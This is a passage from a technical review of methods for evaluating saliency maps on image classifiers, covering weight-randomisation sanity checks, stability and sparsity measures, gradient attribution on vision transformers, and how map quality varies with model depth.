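SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

μ is the mean of a patch, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the patches are unrelated, their covariance is near zero, and so is the SSIM as long as C₂ is small. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore get close to the best possible score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of the plain gradient's success in 2018.

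The second fault is that randomisation starts at the output, which leaves the early layers intact. Strong signals from these layers tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised unit, and one group's activations are ten times as strong as the other's. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it. A faithful map should therefore keep highlighting many of the same areas, and a noisier map would score better.

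In a ResNet, the shortcuts around each block preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals. The map from layer-wise relevance propagation barely changed, which was correct because the output had barely changed either. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank methods that pass. They also report that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the signs of its scores are kept.

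### Revised tests and current practice

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two revised versions of the weight-randomisation test, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) also presents. The smooth version averages over noisy copies of the input to reduce the effect of speckle on the result. The efficient version randomises all the weights at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so there is no need to choose a layer order or a similarity measure. The 2023 paper reports that both versions are more reliable than the original. The efficient version may still give the plain gradient an unfairly low score, because a map that is already speckled cannot become much more complex.

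Results can depend heavily on the order in which layers are randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that uses random masks instead of gradients. For the fourth of five layers, the correlation with the original map was 0.02 when layers were randomised from the top down, −0.18 from the bottom up, and 0.92 when only that layer was randomised.

Researchers still use the original test, but it has no standard version. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to be interpretable. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new method on the CNN VGG-16, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applies it to a method that searches for pixels sufficient to preserve the model's output. Cedro and Chlebus use it to compare models of different sizes.

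| Study | Weights replaced | Comparison of maps |
|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Visual Transformers* | Layer by layer, from the last to the first | Absolute rank and Pearson correlations |
| *Hidden Monotonicity* | The last three feed-forward layers | Three similarity measures |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?* | All | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and overlap |
| Cedro and Chlebus | Ten randomly chosen layers | One minus the absolute correlation |

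These choices affect the measured similarity. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, the similarity of plain gradient maps before and after randomisation was 0.188, 0.416 or 0.353, depending on the measure. The paper cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and keeps the test as a complementary diagnostic, but it still describes the version of its method with the lowest similarity as performing best. Binder and colleagues warned against this kind of ranking.

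*What Pixels Are Enough?* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.278 after randomising every weight, and an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.042 between the regions selected before and after. Two unrelated regions that each cover 8% of an image would overlap by about the same amount, so a low overlap is convincing only when the size of the regions is also given.

### What a pass and a fail establish

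*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Passing shows that the map responds to the weights, but not that the highlighted pixels are the ones that matter, because noise also passes.

A saliency method can fail the randomisation test even if it depends on the model's weights. The map may stay much the same because the image contains only one object, because the randomised network still produces similar output, or because the tester discarded the signs of the map's values. A fail is strong evidence against the method only after the tester has ruled out these causes by replacing all the weights, confirming that the logits have changed, keeping the signs where they carry meaning, and using images that contain something the trained network should ignore. If the map still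 does not change, it cannot help anyone find a fault in the model.

Someone with a single deployed classifier can use weight randomisation as a first check, since it requires the model's weights and a few images but no annotations or further training.

### Shuffling the pixels

Input randomisation leaves the model unchanged but destroys the image's spatial structure. Cedro and Chlebus shuffled the pixels of pet photographs, computed new maps, and measured the distance between the old and new maps as the square root of the summed squared differences between scores. A larger distance means the map changed more. On ResNet-18, the distance was 0.007 for the plain gradient and 0.082 for Grad-CAM.

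The distance does not establish that Grad-CAM is the more faithful method, because it depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between methods. Doubling a network's logits, for example, would double the distance for a plain gradient map. Dividing each map by its total magnitude before measuring the distance would make the comparison fairer.

A small distance is not always a fault either. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so shuffling the pixels does not change the map, even though the map shows the model's sensitivity exactly. An edge detector's output changes greatly when the pixels are shuffled, but it does not depend on the model at all. The shuffling test can show that a method responds to the arrangement of the image, which helps detect a map that looks the same for every patient. Weight randomisation is still needed to show that the map depends on the network.

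### Measures of stability

Stability tests make much smaller changes to the image. They use only altered images that leave the prediction unchanged, since the map may well need to change if the prediction does.

To measure stability under input noise, Bhusal and colleagues add normally distributed noise to an image and calculate the SSIM between the maps for the clean and noisy versions. A high value is good here, whereas a low value is good after weight randomisation. The two tests are more informative together, because a map of pure noise would do well in the randomisation test and badly in this one, while an edge detector would do the reverse.

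Maximum sensitivity measures the worst case instead of a typical one. If φ(x) is the map for image x, it is

maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ over all images x′ within a distance r of x

Software usually estimates this maximum from a limited number of random samples, so the true value may be higher. Many implementations also divide by ‖φ(x)‖ so that larger scores alone do not make a map look less stable.

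Relative Output Stability (ROS) takes into account how much the model's output changed:

ROS = max over x′ of ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, ε)

The first division is pixel by pixel, z(x) is the list of logits, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower ratios are better. Suppose the scores of a two-pixel map change from (0.40, 0.10) to (0.20, 0.10). The relative changes are 0.5 and 0, so the numerator is 0.5. If the logits changed by 0.05, the ratio is 10. If they changed by 0.5, the ratio is 1, because a larger change in the output justifies a larger change in the map.

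ROS is fragile because it divides each pixel's change by that pixel's original score. If the second pixel had gone from 0.001 to 0.011, a change too small to see, the ratio for a logit change of 0.05 would be about 200 instead of 10. Maps with many scores near zero can therefore look unstable, which may contribute to the worse ROS that Bhusal and colleagues found after adversarial training. ROS also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling the logits doubles the denominator without altering the relative changes in the map, so the ratio halves.

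All three measures depend on the network as well as the attribution method. If the network's gradient fluctuates between nearly identical images, a map that fluctuates with it represents the gradient accurately.

### Stable and sparse, but wrong

A map can also be stable because it does not depend on the model. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, (0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90), and a model's logit is five times the first pixel. The correct gradient map is (5, 0, 0, 0). An edge detector that scores each pixel by its absolute difference from the next one, with zero for the last pixel, gives (0, 0.80, 0, 0). After a little noise, the image becomes (0.11, 0.10, 0.89, 0.90) and the edge map becomes (0.01, 0.79, 0.01, 0). The edge map is very stable, changing by only about 2% of its size, but it is wrong because the second pixel has no effect on the logit. The edge map would be the same if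 the logit were five times the last pixel instead.

The edge map is also as sparse as a four-pixel map can be. Sparsity is the degree to which the attribution falls on a few pixels, and Bhusal and colleagues measure it with the Gini index. They sort the d magnitudes from smallest to largest, so that φ₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest, and compute

Gini = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (φ₍ₖ₎ / total magnitude) × (d − k + 0.5)/d

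A map with equal scores everywhere has an index of 0. In the edge map, only the largest score is above zero, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.5/4 = 0.75, the maximum for four pixels. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the maximum is almost exactly 1.

The index does not depend on where the scores are, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave the index unchanged, even if all the attribution moved from the lungs to the corners. A sparse map can also be wrong when the real evidence is spread out, as in a lung disease that affects the whole chest.

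A map's sparsity should also be compared with that of random noise. The Gini index, which measures sparsity, is about 0.41 for normally distributed noise and 0.50 for Laplace noise, which has somewhat more extreme values. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, plain gradient maps of ordinarily trained networks scored between 0.49 and 0.54, hardly more than noise. Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images on black backgrounds. Some of that sparsity comes from the images, because the method gives black pixels a score of zero when its baseline is zero.

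### Repeatability across training runs

Retraining an architecture from a different random start usually gives a network with similar accuracy but different weights. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, tested whether the saliency maps also stay similar. They trained two InceptionV3 networks separately to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and compared their maps for the same images. They also compared maps from InceptionV3 with maps from DenseNet-121.

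The maps from the two InceptionV3 networks differed considerably for every method. Between InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM maps were the most similar, and those from SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients were the least similar. Arun and colleagues present the rank correlations as a chart, so the order of the methods is easier to read than the size of the gaps between them. Each comparison used only one pair of networks, so the results cannot show how much agreement varies between retrainings.

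A faithful method can have low repeatability, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, and their correct maps would then differ. High repeatability is also ambiguous, because an edge detector would give identical maps for every network, and coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's have less detail that can differ. Grad-CAM's result is more encouraging than its coarseness alone would suggest, because its maps also changed the most when Arun and colleagues randomised the weights.

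In the same study, plain gradient maps did not degrade much under randomisation, which seems to contradict the 2018 result. This may be partly because Arun and colleagues used the Dice score to measure how much each map overlapped a box around the disease. A map that overlaps the box poorly to begin with can change completely without its score falling much.

Average scores over many images can be more repeatable than single maps, but not for every method. Cedro and Chlebus trained each model three times and scored maps for 200 test images per run. For DenseNet-121 on the COVID-19 X-rays, RRA was 0.283 (standard deviation 0.01) for the plain gradient and 0.221 (standard deviation 0.05) for Grad-CAM. If two models are each trained only once, a gap of 0.05 between their Grad-CAM scores could therefore come from the random start alone.

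## Applying gradient methods to vision transformers

Gradient methods run on a vision transformer much as they do on a CNN, because backpropagation works on any network made of differentiable steps. But on a ViT they lose two properties that justify them on a ResNet. The products of inputs and gradients no longer account for the whole logit, even with the constants included, and Grad-CAM's weights no longer describe the last layer exactly.

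### Products and layer normalisation

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, trace the first problem to a property they call FullGrad-completeness. A network f with inputs xᵢ and bias terms bⱼ has this property if

f = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

If all the inputs and biases are multiplied by a factor t, then by the chain rule the right-hand side of the formula is the rate at which the output changes with t at t = 1. The formula therefore holds when the output is proportional to t. This is true at almost every image for a CNN built from convolutions, average pooling, ReLUs, shortcuts and fixed batch normalisation.

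The proportion does not hold in transformers because they multiply and divide quantities that all depend on the image. Attention multiplies the content of each token by a weight computed from the tokens. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation. GELU, the smooth function that most ViTs use instead of ReLU, multiplies each value by a gate computed from that value.

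The simplest case is a product, f = x₁ × x₂. At (3, 4) the output is 12 and the gradients are 4 and 3. Input times gradient gives 3 × 4 = 12 for the first input and 4 × 3 = 12 for the second. These sum to 24, twice the output, because doubling both inputs quadruples the product.

Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. The mean of (1, 1, 3, 3) is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are (−1, −1, 1, 1). The gradients of the last normalised value with respect to the four inputs are (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5). Input times gradient gives 0, 0, −1.5 and 1.5, which add up to zero, although the output is 1. The sum must be zero because scaling the input, for example doubling it to (2, 2, 6, 6), leaves the normalised values unchanged. In practice the sum is only close to zero, since software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

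A standard ViT normalises the class token just before it computes the logits. Immediately before that step, the products of the class token's features and their gradients sum to almost zero, whatever the value of the logit. The gradient still measures exactly how the logit responds to a small change in the features, but input times gradient does not measure how much each feature contributes to the logit.

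Integrated Gradients should avoid the problem, because its scores add up to the change in the logit on any smooth network. But layer normalisation makes the integral hard to approximate. On a straight path from zero to (1, 1, 3, 3), the normalised values change only very close to zero, so evenly spaced steps miss the change. Mehri and colleagues prove that for layer normalisation alone, with a fixed number of steps and a zero baseline, the total of the scores approaches zero as the small constant added to the variance shrinks.

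In a complete ViT, the failure is less extreme because the biases and position information added to each patch keep the tokens away from zero. The scores from Integrated Gradients with 50 steps still missed the correct total by 6.2 on average across seven transformers, compared with 8.3 for input times gradient. Checking the total is therefore even more important on a transformer than on a CNN.

### Correcting the backward pass

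LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. For layer normalisation, it treats the standard deviation as a constant. In the example, the gradients become (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75) and the scores become −0.25, −0.25, −0.75 and 2.25, which add up to the correct output of 1. Where a network multiplies two parallel branches, LibraGrad halves the gradient of each, which reduces the total from 24 to 12. It also treats attention weights and GELU gates as constants, so the gradient passes only through the values they multiply. These changes add no computing time.

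The corrected map no longer shows the model's true gradient. Because it treats the attention weights as fixed, it cannot show the influence of a patch that matters only because it directs the class token's attention to another patch. Completeness also doesn't determine how the total should be divided among pixels. ResNets have the completeness property, yet input times gradient scored only 0.070 on a ResNet-50 in the single-deletion test by Hesse and colleagues. Experiments are needed to show whether the correction helps.

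Mehri and colleagues tested seven transformers and MLP-Mixer, an architecture without attention. In their deletion test, they removed patches from the model's input entirely, starting with the highest-scored, and recorded how often the model kept its original prediction. The score is 100 minus the average percentage of predictions kept, so higher is better. They also compared the maps with pixel masks of the object, using average precision, which is high when patches on the object rank above background patches. The table gives averages over the seven transformers. FullGrad+ sums input times gradient and bias times gradient over all layers.

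| Method | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, corrected | Precision, ordinary | Precision, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.4 | | 38.3 | |
| Input times gradient | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Grad-CAM variant | 39.8 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 56.5 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Ordinary input-times-gradient was barely better than random at finding the object. The correction made a large difference but did not improve every result, although the paper calls the improvement universal. On the transformer DeiT3-H, it lowered the Grad-CAM variant's precision from 60.3 to 46.7. On medical X-rays with ViT-B, it lowered input-times-gradient's deletion score from 25.5 to 21.6 but raised FullGrad+'s from 32.8 to 43.2.

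Removing one part of the correction at a time on a transformer called EVA2-S showed how much each part mattered. The deletion score of FullGrad+ fell from 71.7 to 49.9 without the change to layer normalisation, almost as low as the 48.0 of the uncorrected method. It fell to 65.2 without the change to attention and to 71.6 without the change to activation functions. On the pixel masks, however, removing either the layer normalisation change or the attention change lowered precision from 79.4 to about 72. The parts also interact, since removing both of these changes gave a deletion score of 61.2, better than removing the layer normalisation change alone.

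The same study covers four sizes of ViT. Deletion scores fall steeply from the tiny model to the large one, but the score for deleting patches in random order also falls, from 40.5 to 29.5. This suggests that the larger model needs fewer patches to recognise an image. A fairer comparison also uses the opposite test, which deletes the lowest-scored patches first and gives a higher score when the model keeps its prediction. The average of the two scores is about 50 for a random order at every model size.

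| Method | Tiny | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 62.3 | 57.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 54.7 |
| FullGrad+ | 69.7 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| FullGrad+, corrected | 80.3 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Grad-CAM variant, corrected | 71.6 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 67.8 |

Most methods do worse as the model grows, with or without the correction, which adds 9 to 12 points to FullGrad+ at every size. The corrected Grad-CAM variant is an exception, improving slightly up to the base model. Because there is only one model of each size, the effect of size cannot be separated from that of other differences between the models, such as their training.

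### Grad-CAM on tokens

Grad-CAM needs a grid of features, which a ViT does not have. ViT-B/16 produces 196 patch tokens for a 224-pixel image. The software leaves out the class token, arranges the patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid with 768 features at each position, and applies the usual Grad-CAM formulas.

Grad-CAM fails on a standard ViT when the grid of patch tokens is taken from the end of the network, the natural choice for people used to CNNs. Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, so the layers after the last attention layer process each token separately. The classifier uses only the class token, so changing a patch token at this stage cannot change the logit, and the gradient of the logit with respect to every patch token is exactly zero. All the Grad-CAM weights are then zero, and the result is a blank map or an error, depending on how the software rescales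 it.

The solution is to take the patch tokens before the last attention layer, while they can still influence the class token. Nishankar and colleagues use the normalisation step at the start of the last transformer block, but the output of the previous block also works. Transformers that average their patch tokens to make the prediction don't have this problem, because each patch token in the final grid contributes directly to the logit. A quick check on any model is to print the largest gradient at the chosen layer and confirm that it isn't zero.

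Even at the right layer, a Grad-CAM map is only approximate for a vision transformer, whereas it is exact for a ResNet. An attention layer, a feed-forward layer and normalisation steps come between the patch tokens and the logit, so the Grad-CAM weights are a linear approximation.

Results can also depend heavily on the implementation. In the main experiment by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM's average sensitivity to small input changes was 1.94 on ViT-B/16, seven times as high as on ResNet-50. When they repeated the test on 100 images with a simpler implementation, the average was 0.27 on the ViT and 0.32 on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM's apparent instability on this transformer may therefore come from the software or from a few extreme images.

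Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives, remained unstable in the repeated test. Its median sensitivity on ViT-B/16 was 2.03, but its mean was 18.1 because some images had far higher values, up to 523. The researchers attribute this instability to the ratio's denominator, which can come close to zero when every token affects every other. Consistent with this, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM on Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows.

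### Attention rollout

Attention rollout avoids gradients and follows the attention weights through the network. Let A be a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and I the identity matrix, which represents the shortcut that carries each token forward unchanged. Starting from R₀ = I, the method computes

R_L = ½ × (A_L + I) × R_(L−1)

for each layer L, and takes the row for the class token as the map.

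Suppose an image has two patches, and in each of two layers the class token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first patch and 0.2 to the second, while each patch attends equally to both. After one layer, the patches score 0.4 and 0.1. After two layers, they score 0.525 and 0.225, so their ratio falls from 4 to 2.3. In this example, exchanging information between patches flattens the map as the network gets deeper.

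A flat map has little room to change, which helps explain why rollout had the lowest sensitivity on ViT-B/16 but hardly beat a random point at finding the object. Mehri and colleagues found similar results on ViT-L, where rollout's average precision against pixel masks was 39.9, compared with 42.0 for random scores. Rollout also ignores what the tokens contain and how the classifier uses them. It applies only to models with a class token and a full table of attention weights, which excludes many newer transformers.

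### Thirteen methods on eight models

Nishankar and colleagues (August 2026) asked whether a method that works well on a CNN also works well on transformers. They compared six gradient methods, two versions of Grad-CAM, two attention-based methods and three methods that cover or alter parts of the image. They used ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B, PVT-v2 (which shortens the list of tokens before computing attention), MaxViT-S (which alternates between local and image-wide attention), MobileViT-v2 (which mixes convolution and attention), and two sizes of EfficientViT (which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation).

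The researchers measured faithfulness, localisation, stability, concentration and computing time. Each map explained the predicted class, and they took its absolute values before scoring it. Taking absolute values may have disadvantaged Integrated Gradients, which did better with signed scores in the single-deletion test. The table compares the two best-known models. VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad, uses the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

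| Method | Peak in box, ResNet-50 | Peak in box, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| Input times gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 16.41 |
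| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 17.18 |

On the ViT, the plain gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients were barely better than picking a random point, which would score about 0.61. They did no better on Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, scoring 0.56 to 0.67. On MobileViT-v2 they scored 0.88 to 0.90, about as well as on the CNN. SmoothGrad's score fell the least of the six gradient methods on ViT-B/16, which suggests that part of the signal is present but obscured by noise.

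The ranking of methods changed from model to model. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.35, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was 0.17. Grad-CAM ranked first on ResNet-50 and last on that EfficientViT. But some of the disagreement comes from the measure. Eight of the 11 methods that run on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 there, so tiny differences determined their order.

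Both faithfulness measures delete pixels and compare the change in output with the attributions. The faithfulness correlation, which deletes random sets of pixels, stayed between −0.07 and 0.09 throughout and did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57). On the other measure, which deletes pixels in steps, Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50, 0.013 on ViT-B/16 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The differences between methods on this measure were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

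The plain gradient's attribution was more concentrated on the ViT than on ResNet-50 (sparseness of 0.64 versus 0.46), but a smaller share of it fell on the object (30% versus 44%).

On average, the gradient methods took 21 to 40 milliseconds per map, except Integrated Gradients, which took 480. Occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, took 11 seconds. Smaller differences than these are not informative. For example, SmoothGrad appears faster than the plain gradient, although it has to compute many gradients.

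Some of the published averages also appear to come from far fewer images than the stated 1,000. All 33 box scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 images. The faithfulness correlations are also consistent with 50 images. They vary by about 0.23 from image to image, so chance alone would make averages over 50 images differ by about 0.033, and averages over 1,000 by about 0.007. The actual averages differ by 0.031. If only 50 images were used, a box score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.065, and the faithfulness correlation may have failed to separate the methods because there was too little data.

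### Bounding boxes and pixel masks

Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline for two versions of Grad-CAM and four gradient methods. The results for Grad-CAM and VarGrad show that the choice of test matters.

| Model | Grad-CAM, peak in box | Grad-CAM, share in mask | VarGrad, share in mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
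| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM scores perfectly on three transformers, but its maps for those models place 40% to 49% of their attribution off the object. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight models, although it looked weaker in the box test. Part of VarGrad's advantage may come from the squaring used to compute variance, which makes high scores dominate the total, rather than from better information.

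The gap between the two tests is not entirely due to the boxes, because the first test uses only the highest point and the second uses the whole map. A share of 0.51 is also almost three times its chance level, while a perfect box score is only 1.6 times chance. Measuring the share of attribution inside the boxes as well would show how much of the gap comes from the shape of the region.

Method rankings also agree more closely between a CNN and a standard ViT when scored with pixel masks instead of boxes. For the six methods with mask scores, the rank correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is 0.82 in the mask test and 0.56 in the box test. The mask-test correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT is −0.09. Six methods are too few for a precise estimate, but the failure on linear attention appears in both tests.

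The researchers confirmed that EfficientViT's final grid is 7 by 7, like Swin's, so a missing or coarser grid is not the cause. EfficientViT's features were more evenly spread across the image, with a variation of 0.29 relative to the mean, against 0.56 for Swin. The researchers suggest that linear attention spreads information so widely that a position in the grid no longer corresponds to a place in the image. This measurement used 20 images and does not prove the explanation.

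### Medical images

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, using ResNet-50, a ViT and CLIP, whose image model is a ViT trained to match pictures with captions. It ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad came first overall on ResNet-50 but second to last on the ViT, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP. The table gives average ranks by type of image, where lower is better and 6 is the middle.

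| Images | Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM, ViT | SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2.67 | 2.17 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| CT | 7.78 | 4.00 | 5.78 | 7.33 |
| Eye | 4.42 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 7.58 |
| Microscopy | 4.72 | 3.06 | 4.17 | 6.61 |
| Skin | 5.50 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 7.33 |
| Ultrasound | 4.83 | 5.33 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

A good result on photographs did not guarantee a good result on medical images. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best method for ImageNet and the worst for CT. In the transformer tests, it led on three of the five medical groups, but those tests used MedViT, which combines convolution with attention, while the ImageNet tests used a plain ViT. The change in Grad-CAM's rank on transformers could therefore come from the images, the network or both.

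Other problems make the average ranks uncertain. One of the six measures is based on the model's confidence and another on whether its answer is correct. Their values should differ, but they are identical in every published comparison of methods for ImageNet and for ResNet-50 on the medical data, so averaging them counts the same numbers twice and distorts the result. On two medical datasets, ResNet-50 gave every image the same label, so both measures were exactly 0.5 for all methods. The ImageNet ranks also differ between the main paper (2.67 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50) and its supplement (4.50).

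Kowsar and colleagues describe these two measures as localisation, but neither uses an annotated region. Both measure how the model responds when parts of a blurred image are restored, so by this report's definitions they test faithfulness.

Their ImageNet results include another method that runs on a transformer but doesn't work as intended. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient have the same insertion and deletion scores on the ViT, to three decimal places. Guided Backpropagation changes how gradients pass through ReLUs, but this ViT uses GELUs, so the method left the gradients unchanged.

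### Opposite verdicts on transformers

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) concluded that most saliency methods explain transformers better than CNNs. However, the plain gradient and related methods get better box and mask scores on CNNs. Both findings can be right because the tests measure different things.

COSE alters images in simple ways and checks whether the saliency map responds as it should. For example, flipping a photograph of a dog from left to right should also flip the map. Suppose a CNN's map highlights the dog both times but with different speckle, while a transformer's map highlights the same patch of grass beside the dog both times. The transformer would do better on consistency and the CNN would do better against a pixel mask of the dog, but neither test would show whether the transformer used the grass to classify the image.

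Deletion and insertion can even give conflicting results for the same maps. The following ImageNet scores come from Kowsar and colleagues. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The random-direction version of Integrated Gradients follows random paths and serves as a lower bound.

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ViT | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
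| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.404 | 0.055 | 0.143 |
| Random-direction version | 0.149 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.169 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.086 | 0.163 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.406 | 0.083 | 0.142 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.525 | 0.165 | 0.138 |

Integrated Gradients scores higher on the ViT than on ResNet-50 for both insertion, where higher is better, and deletion, where lower is better. This is probably because the ViT stays more confident when much of the image is missing, which raises both scores regardless of the map. The lower bound rises by almost the same amount. Integrated Gradients beats it by 0.171 on ResNet-50 and 0.164 on the ViT for insertion, and by 0.027 and 0.026, respectively, for deletion. Relative to the lower bound, the maps are about equally good on the two models.

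Results on stability also conflict. Kowsar and colleagues found the plain gradient more stable on the ViT than on ResNet-50 (sensitivities of 0.336 and 0.477), while Nishankar and colleagues found it much less stable (2.69 and 0.77). The published details do not explain the reversal. A few extreme images could explain it, as could differences in software, since changing the implementation moved Grad-CAM's sensitivity on one ViT from 1.94 to 0.27. Comparing a CNN with a transformer requires the same code and images for both, medians as well as averages, and the score of an uninformative map on each model.

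## Comparing maps from smaller and larger models

One reason to expect less reliable saliency maps from larger models is the argument that gradients become noisier as a network gets deeper. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, calculated how fast this happens in networks with random weights.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi and colleagues began with a toy network that turns one number into another, with 200 ReLUs in each layer, and computed its gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next, an effect they call shattering.

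The gradients for two images become less correlated with depth because different images activate different units. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths through active units, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Suppose each image activates half of the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units in a layer are active for both images. Then half of the units active for one image are also active for the other, so after L layers the two images share 1/2^L of their active paths. The paths they don't share have random, unrelated weights, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L.

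The correlation between two images' gradients decays more slowly with depth in a residual network, because the shortcuts carry the gradient whichever units are active. In each block, the shortcut and the layer contribute equally to the variance of the gradient. Two images share all of the shortcut's contribution and half of the layer's, so each block multiplies the correlation by (1 + ½)/(1 + 1) = 3/4. Batch normalisation shrinks the relative contribution of later blocks, which slows the decay much further, to roughly 1/√L at depth L.

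The table applies the three rates to the number of residual blocks in common ResNets. For the plain network, L counts layers.

| L | Plain network | Residual, no batch normalisation | Residual, batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (ResNet-18) | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 16 (ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 33 (ResNet-101) | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.17 |

The last column applies to ordinary ResNets, because they use batch normalisation. The predicted correlation there halves between ResNet-18 and ResNet-101, a much smaller decline than in plain networks. Balduzzi and colleagues confirmed the general pattern on small photographs with CNNs of 2 to 50 layers. The gradients of the plain CNNs quickly lost their structure as depth increased, while those of the 50-layer residual network kept it.

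This theory concerns untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but they did not calculate by how much. The theory also applies only to pairs of images that share no more active units than chance would produce. Two nearly identical images share many more, so their gradients should be more alike than the table suggests. The theory does not cover the correlation between neighbouring pixels of a single map, which determines how speckled the map looks. Shattering is therefore a reason to check whether deeper models produce worse maps, but only experiments on trained networks can show whether they do.

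### Eleven models on three datasets

Cedro and Chlebus (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained four ResNets, with 18 to 101 layers, once each on 4,369 chest X-rays of healthy people and COVID-19 patients. They scored the networks' maps from three gradient methods against marked regions. The four networks' scores did not differ significantly in 11 of 12 statistical tests. The exception was the plain gradient on COVID-19 images, where RRA fell steadily from 0.199 for ResNet-18 to 0.175 for ResNet-101. Classification accuracy also fell, from 98.4% to 95.9%, so ResNet-101 may have had worse maps because it had learned the task less well.

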